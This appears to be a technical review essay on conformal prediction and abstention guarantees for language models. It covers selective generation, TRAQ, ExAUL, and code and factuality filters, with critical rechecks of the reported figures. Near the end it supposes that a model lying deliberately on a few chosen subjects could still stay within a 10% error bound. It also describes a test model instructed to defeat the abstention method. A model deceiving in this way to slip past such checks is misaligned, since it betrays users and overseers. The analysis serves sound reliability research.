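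Park and colleagues' meta-learning paper considers a model that adapts to a new task with only a few labelled examples. Their example is a self-driving car company that has data from several US states and wants to expand to Alaska. The algorithm computes a PAC threshold for each known region, treats those thresholds as data, and picks one low enough to work for most new regions. The guarantee may fail for some combinations of new region and labelled examples, and a third probability, α, limits how often this happens.

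The new assumption is that regions are independent draws from one distribution, but companies usually choose where to expand. The method's binomial test also requires at least 59 regions when α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, more than the number of US states.

ACon², which Park published with Osbert Bastani and Taesoo Kim in 2023, deals with manipulated data. Programs on a blockchain can't look up outside prices themselves, so they rely on feeds that an attacker may manipulate. ACon² builds a prediction set for each feed and keeps the prices that appear in enough of the sets. Its guarantee requires a known limit on the number of manipulated feeds. The guarantee also allows prices to drift over time, because ACon² updates its sets as new prices arrive.

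### Guarantees without a fixed distribution

Updating the sets continually makes it possible to drop the fixed distribution altogether. The standard example is adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced. After each prediction, the method adjusts the error rate it is aiming for:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(ε − errₜ)

Here αₜ is the working error rate in round t, ε is the target, and errₜ is 1 if the set missed the truth and 0 otherwise. A miss makes the next set more conservative, and a hit makes it slightly less so. A larger step size γ makes the sets adapt faster to change but also fluctuate more.

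If αₜ falls below zero, the method returns every answer and can't miss, so αₜ never drifts far outside the range from 0 to 1. This is enough to prove that after T rounds the average error differs from ε by at most

( max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ ) / (Tγ)

With a 10% target error rate and the paper's step size of 0.005, the gap between the average error rate and the target is at most 18 percentage points after 1,000 rounds and 1.8 after 10,000. The proof assumes nothing about where the data come from. In a test on stock market volatility, a method with a fixed error rate failed to cover Fannie Mae's volatility during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive method stayed close to its target.

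However, the guarantee covers only the average over the whole stream, which *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls "a weaker guarantee". A method that repeatedly returned the set of all possible answers nine times and then an empty set would also have a 10% error rate, but it would be useless. Some newer methods guarantee more when the data are well behaved. *Online Conformal Prediction via Online Optimization* (Areces, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) keeps the long-run guarantee and adds that, for random data, the coverage at each step approaches the target if a linearity condition holds.

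Park's latest paper on the problem, *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-Bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (Yang, Kim and Park, 2026), replaces the fixed distribution with an adversary that may choose each example after seeing how the method behaved earlier. The method also receives the correct label only if its prediction set contained that label. The mushroom app would get this kind of feedback if users picked the right species when it was on the list and otherwise reported only that it was missing.

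The method chooses among a fixed number of thresholds, 200 in the ImageNet tests, and is more likely to pick those that have done well. When a set contains the correct answer, the method can work out how every other threshold would have done. When the set misses the answer, the method can infer that every higher threshold would have missed it too. The analysis concerns *regret*, the gap between the method's total loss and that of the best single threshold in hindsight. Park's group had already linked regret to error rates in earlier work on language models.

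The long-run guarantee is that the error rate will not stay above the target, but the proof is weaker than it looks. The theorem limits the excess error to the average regret plus a remainder. This remainder depends on the method's own ratio of hits to misses, and expanding its formula shows that it contains the excess error itself. Yang and colleagues found that the measured remainder shrank with more rounds in every setting they tried, but they did not prove that it vanishes.

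An earlier step in their proof gives a sounder argument. With a 10% target, the loss is 0.91 for a miss and 0.19 for a hit, apart from a small adjustment for set size that shrinks as the number of rounds grows. Returning every label never misses, so its loss is about 0.19 each round. A method whose average regret vanishes must therefore eventually miss very rarely. This limits errors but doesn't guarantee that the sets will stay small.

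The test results were mixed. Yang and colleagues simulated changing data by altering the score function every 10,000 rounds. On ImageNet, the error rate was still 14.1% after 70,000 rounds, above the 10% target, with 64.8 labels per set. On a smaller regression task with covariate shift, the error rate was 7.2% after 50,000 rounds, below the same target. A comparison method that always received the correct label came closer to the target and produced smaller sets.

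Gibbs and Candès's adaptive conformal inference has a stronger bound than Yang and colleagues' new method. After 50,000 rounds, its average error is guaranteed to be within 0.4 percentage points of a 10% target, while the largest term alone in the new method's bound exceeds 40 points. Yang and colleagues think a sharper analysis could improve their bound. Adaptive conformal inference updates using only whether the prediction set missed the true label, and the new setting always reveals this. With a fixed calibration set, it could therefore run on the same limited feedback and keep its guarantee. The new method could still produce smaller sets because it learns from the observed labels, but Yang and colleagues did not compare the two methods in their experiments.

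## Can language models be given such guarantees, and are they useful?

The mushroom app can return a prediction set because it chooses from a fixed list of species. A language model could produce an unlimited number of sentences, so a set large enough to be safe may be too large to be useful. The right answer can also be worded in many ways. "Tom Felton plays Draco Malfoy" and "The actor who plays Draco Malfoy is Tom Felton" mean the same thing, but a method that requires an exact match with a reference answer counts one of them as an error.

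*Conformal Language Modeling*, by Victor Quach and colleagues, gets around this by sampling answers from the model one after another to build a set. Someone still has to pick an answer from the set, and the guarantee doesn't cover that choice. Park's group mostly turned to abstention instead.

### Selective generation

*Selective Generation for Controllable Language Models* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) adapts an abstention method that Yonatan Geifman and Ran El-Yaniv designed for classifiers. The method bounds the *false discovery rate* (FDR), the share of wrong answers among those the system gives. If a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions and gets 70 wrong, its FDR is 10%, although it answered only 7% of all the questions wrongly. The hospital alarm system lacked this kind of guarantee, because its error limit applied to all alarms rather than to the silenced ones alone.

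An answer counts as correct if it *entails* the reference answer, meaning the reference must be true if the answer is. The algorithm gives each calibration answer a confidence score, keeps those above a threshold, counts how many of these are wrong, and uses the binomial distribution to compute an upper limit on the FDR. It then looks for a threshold that keeps as many answers as possible while this limit stays within the target.

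This is harder than calibrating a prediction set, where a lower threshold never adds misses. Raising the threshold for answers can increase the FDR, since a model may give its highest confidence scores to its mistakes. Lee and colleagues proved that the FDR never rises with the threshold if the scores are perfectly calibrated, but language models' scores seldom are. The algorithm therefore divides δ among all the thresholds it tries, to guard against a result that looks good only by chance at any of them.

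When no threshold meets the target, the algorithm returns the threshold with the lowest upper limit it found and certifies only that limit. A developer who asked for 25% might get a certificate for 40%. The certificate is still valid, but anyone who relies on it has to check the limit it certifies.

Human judgments of entailment are expensive, so the researchers also used a second model, an entailment classifier, to label answers that nobody had checked. Its mistakes enter the calculation explicitly:

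true FDR = share the classifier marks wrong − share it marks wrong by mistake + share it marks correct by mistake

Suppose the classifier marks 180 of 1,000 answers as wrong, 30 of them by mistake, and passes 20 wrong answers. The true number of errors is 180 − 30 + 20 = 170. The PAC set algorithm bounds the last term, the number of wrong answers passed. Its "set" contains every answer that the classifier accepts as entailing the reference, and a stricter threshold can only reduce the number of wrong answers in it. Binomial bounds limit the other two terms.

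The tests used Natural Questions, a collection of real search-engine queries, with a 25% target and δ = 0.02. Using 10,000 machine-labelled answers and three quarters of the human labels, the method answered 73.3% of the questions with GPT-3.5-Turbo and 31.7% with Alpaca-7B, a much weaker model. With all the human labels and no machine ones, it answered 75.4% and 29.6%, so the machine labels made up for most of the missing human labels.

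The paper reports FDRs of 15.9% and 6.9%, but these appear to be wrong answers as a share of all test questions, not of the answered ones. In the same table, a comparison method answered 3.3% of Alpaca's roughly 1,475 test questions, or 49. Its reported FDR of 0.68% would mean a third of one wrong answer out of 49, but ten out of 1,475. On this reading, the main method's FDRs were about 21.7% and 21.6%, which still meet the target. Lee and colleagues worried that their bound was too loose, especially for Alpaca, but the recalculated figures suggest that it was fairly tight.

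Both models are long obsolete, and few users would accept an assistant that gets a fifth of its answers wrong. The experiment is better evidence that the mathematics works than that the product would be useful.

The labels are also open to doubt. In one example from the paper, the question is when the film about Benjamin Button came out. The reference answer is 25 December 2008, and the model replied that "The Curious Journey of Benjamin Button" was released in 2008. The researchers marked this as correct, although the year doesn't entail the day and the film is called *The Curious Case of Benjamin Button*. Most people would probably accept the reply, but the labellers were more lenient here than the paper's definition of a correct answer, and the guarantee depends on their labels.

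### Error budgets for systems with several parts

One of the test cases in Park's 2024 seminar was a language model with a search step, known as retrieval-augmented generation. Li, Lee and colleagues, including Park, had developed a guarantee for it in *TRAQ* (2023). Their method returns sets of meanings. It samples 30 answers for each question and passage, groups those that mean the same, and treats the size of each group as the model's confidence in that meaning.

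The search step is allowed an error rate of, say, 5%, and returns a set of passages that contains the most relevant one at least 95% of the time. The answering step is also allowed 5% and returns a set of answers for each of those passages. The system then merges the answer sets. The merged set can miss the right answer only if the search step missed the passage or the answering step missed the answer. The chance that at least one of these errors happens is at most the sum of their chances, so the system misses at most 10% of the time, even if both steps tend to fail on the same questions.

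When error limits add up across parts, the total is easy to keep low for two parts but hard for many. Twenty steps at 1% each give a limit of 20%, and twenty at 5% give 100%, which guarantees nothing. Adding the limits overstates the risk only slightly, since twenty independent steps at 1% would fail 18.2% of the time. To keep the total at 10%, each of the twenty steps needs a limit of 0.5%. The δs also add up, so a single 95% PAC guarantee for the whole chain would take at least 1,196 calibration examples per step, with no errors among them. An AI agent that takes hundreds of actions would need far more, and its developers would have to define a correct intermediate action.

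*TRAQ* also assumes that the right passage is among the top 20 search results and that at least one of the 30 sampled answers is correct. Li and colleagues tested it only on questions that met both conditions, 1,000 from each of four datasets. Real users' questions would not be filtered this way. If the system could not answer 30% of them, a 10% error limit on the rest would allow it to miss the right answer 37% of the time overall. The researchers suggest adding "I do not know" to the set of answers in such cases.

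The sets grew longer as the coverage target rose. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, they held 2.0 to 3.6 distinct meanings on average at 50% coverage and 5.9 to 12.6 at 90%. The PAC version's sets held 7.2 to 21.3 at 90%. When asked who starred with Judy Garland in *A Star Is Born*, the system returned the correct answer, James Mason, along with Lady Gaga, Sid Luft, Danny Kaye and Judy Garland. A person with some knowledge of old films could use that list, but the list alone doesn't show which name is correct.

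### Learning from a thumbs up or down

Selective generation and *TRAQ* both assume that users' questions resemble the calibration questions. Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, dropped that assumption with ExAUL, a method that keeps adjusting its threshold while people use the system. An adversary may choose each question based on everything the system has done so far, but not on the random choice it is about to make. The system receives no reference answers, only a thumbs up or down on the answers it gives.

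Like the group's online method for prediction sets, ExAUL favours thresholds that have done well and learns about many of its 1,000 thresholds from one piece of feedback. The safe fallback in the proof here is to say "I don't know" every time, which produces no wrong answers. A method that does almost as well as this fallback on a loss dominated by errors can't exceed its error target by much.

How far the false discovery rate (FDR) can exceed the target depends on how long the system runs and how often it answers. After 60,000 questions and with δ = 0.05, the theorem allows an FDR about 5 percentage points above the target if the system answers everything, and about 10 points above if it answers half. In tests on GPT-5.4 and other models, the FDR stayed within such margins but sometimes exceeded the target. With a target of 10%, the FDR was 7.0% when 20% of the questions came from Natural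 Questions and the rest from an easier set, TriviaQA, but 13.8% when 80% came from Natural Questions. The rate on each set hardly changed with the mix, at roughly 16–21% on Natural Questions and 5–7% on TriviaQA, so people who asked harder questions got less reliable answers.

In a simulated conversation with a second model that played the user, the FDR fell to about 11% after 15,000 questions, compared with 19% for the same model without abstention. ExAUL also met a 20% target against a model instructed to defeat it. This adversary first asked only hard questions, which taught the system to abstain, and then mixed in easier ones. The theorem also covers the worst possible strategy, which a language model may not find.

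The feedback is a more serious weakness. If users give a thumbs up to a confident falsehood, ExAUL counts it as correct, so its guarantee bounds the rate of complaints. In the tests, another model, GPT-5.4-nano, supplied the feedback, and it agreed with human labels on 91.7% of about 4,300 answers. The 8.3% disagreement rate is almost as large as the 10% target. The earlier method for machine-made labels shows how to account for such mistakes, but it needs a sample of human labels from the same distribution, which the online method was meant to do without.

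### Code that passes most of its tests

A program can be checked better than a sentence because a computer can run it. In *Towards Functional Correctness of Code Models with Selective Generation*, Jeong, Kim and Park (2025) used *fuzzing*, a technique from computer security that feeds a program large numbers of mutated inputs. They ran a reference solution on these inputs, recorded at least 600 input-output pairs for each problem, and used the pairs to test the model's code. This removes the need for human labels, though someone must first write the reference solution.

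Code counts as correct in the main experiments if it would pass at least 65% of such tests. The method assumes independent draws from one distribution, and δ was 0.1. For GPT-4o, the results were:

| Problem set | Error target | Wrong without abstention | Wrong among answers given | Problems answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 30% | 43.1% | 22.4% | 33.7% |
| MBPP | 40% | 29.4% | 30.0% | 99.6% |
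| HumanEval | 30% | 20.7% | 4.9% | 16.4% |
| Mercury | 30% | 17.0% | 16.5% | 99.8% |

The model needed to abstain to meet the target only on APPS, where the method halved the error rate by refusing two problems in three. On HumanEval, the model's error rate was already well below the target, yet the method refused five problems in six. HumanEval has only 164 problems, which is probably too few to certify a looser threshold. High abstention can therefore indicate too little calibration data as well as a weak model.

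Most programmers would not call a function correct if it failed on a third of its inputs. In practice, the lenient definition made little difference on APPS, where the error rate was 22.7% under pass@1, a standard measure that gives no credit for partly correct programs. But the guarantee covers only the 65% standard, and a developer who wants a stricter one has to accept more refusals or a higher error limit.

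### Deleting doubtful claims

Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto (2024) proposed an alternative for longer answers in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*. Their method splits an answer into separate claims, scores each one and deletes those below a calibrated threshold. With a stated probability, every remaining claim is true. A user who asks for a biography gets a shorter one, which is often more helpful than "I don't know". However, the method requires people to label every claim in the calibration answers.

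In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of filter on several families of open models. At strict settings it often deleted everything, and the usual measure counts an empty answer as factual. They proposed measuring accuracy over non-empty answers only. Park's group already does something close to this, since the FDR leaves out every "I don't know". Abstaining more often therefore lowers a system's FDR only if the system is more likely to abstain on questions it would have answered wrongly.

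### When the questions, prompts or settings change

Chen and colleagues also found that the filter's guarantee failed when the questions changed or distracting material appeared, and concluded that calibration data must closely match the conditions of use. They didn't test Park's algorithms. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) tested a more similar method in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*. Their baseline uses the same binomial limit as Park's algorithms on the share of given answers that are wrong. They ran it on multiple-choice questions with three small open models and an allowed error rate of 10%. After a moderate change in the mix of easy and hard questions, the baseline exceeded that rate for some group in up to 47% of trials.

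The proposed remedy is a separate threshold for each group of questions. On the easier of two benchmarks, this eliminated the violations for the two better models, but the share of questions the systems answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. On the harder benchmark, one of those models stopped answering altogether.

Even a new prompt can break the guarantee. Salem and colleagues could restore their method's guarantee by recalibrating after such a change. Recalibration is a reasonable fix for a developer who controls the prompt and knows that it has changed, but it helps less with a general assistant whose users write whatever they like. *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) points out that two wordings of the same question can get different prediction sets even when average coverage holds.

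Changing how a model is run can also break the guarantee, even if the questions and the trained model stay the same. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, calibrated eight models under one configuration and ran them under another, varying settings such as *temperature*, which controls how random the output is, and *quantization*, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. Coverage could fall well below the level suggested by a test with the same settings as calibration, though the size of the drop varied by model and dataset. The drop isn't inevitable, since Salem and colleagues found their own method robust to quantization. But companies routinely change such settings to save money, so recalibrating after every change is safest.

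### Harmful answers and serious mistakes

An FDR of 10% allows 100 errors in 1,000 answers. A wrong film date counts as much as a wrong drug dose, so all 100 errors could be doses. The guarantee doesn't cover harmful answers that are true. Selective generation would count accurate instructions for making a poison as correct. The guarantee also doesn't distinguish deliberate errors from accidental ones, so a model that generally answered honestly but lied on a few chosen subjects could stay within the 10% limit.

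Park's framework can address part of this objection because the developer defines what counts as an error. ExAUL accepts feedback between 0 and 1, so a dangerous mistake could count for more than a trivial one. Work by others applies conformal methods directly to harm. *G-CARB* (2026), for example, proposes a risk budget for the harm that agents' combined actions can cause. The developer then needs a reliable way to judge harm, which is harder to find than a way to check film dates.

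Guarantees against rare disasters also require a lot of data. To certify with 95% confidence that fewer than one answer in 10,000 is catastrophic, a developer would have to check about 30,000 independent answers and find none catastrophic. A service that gave a million answers a day could stay within that limit and still produce almost 100 catastrophic answers daily.
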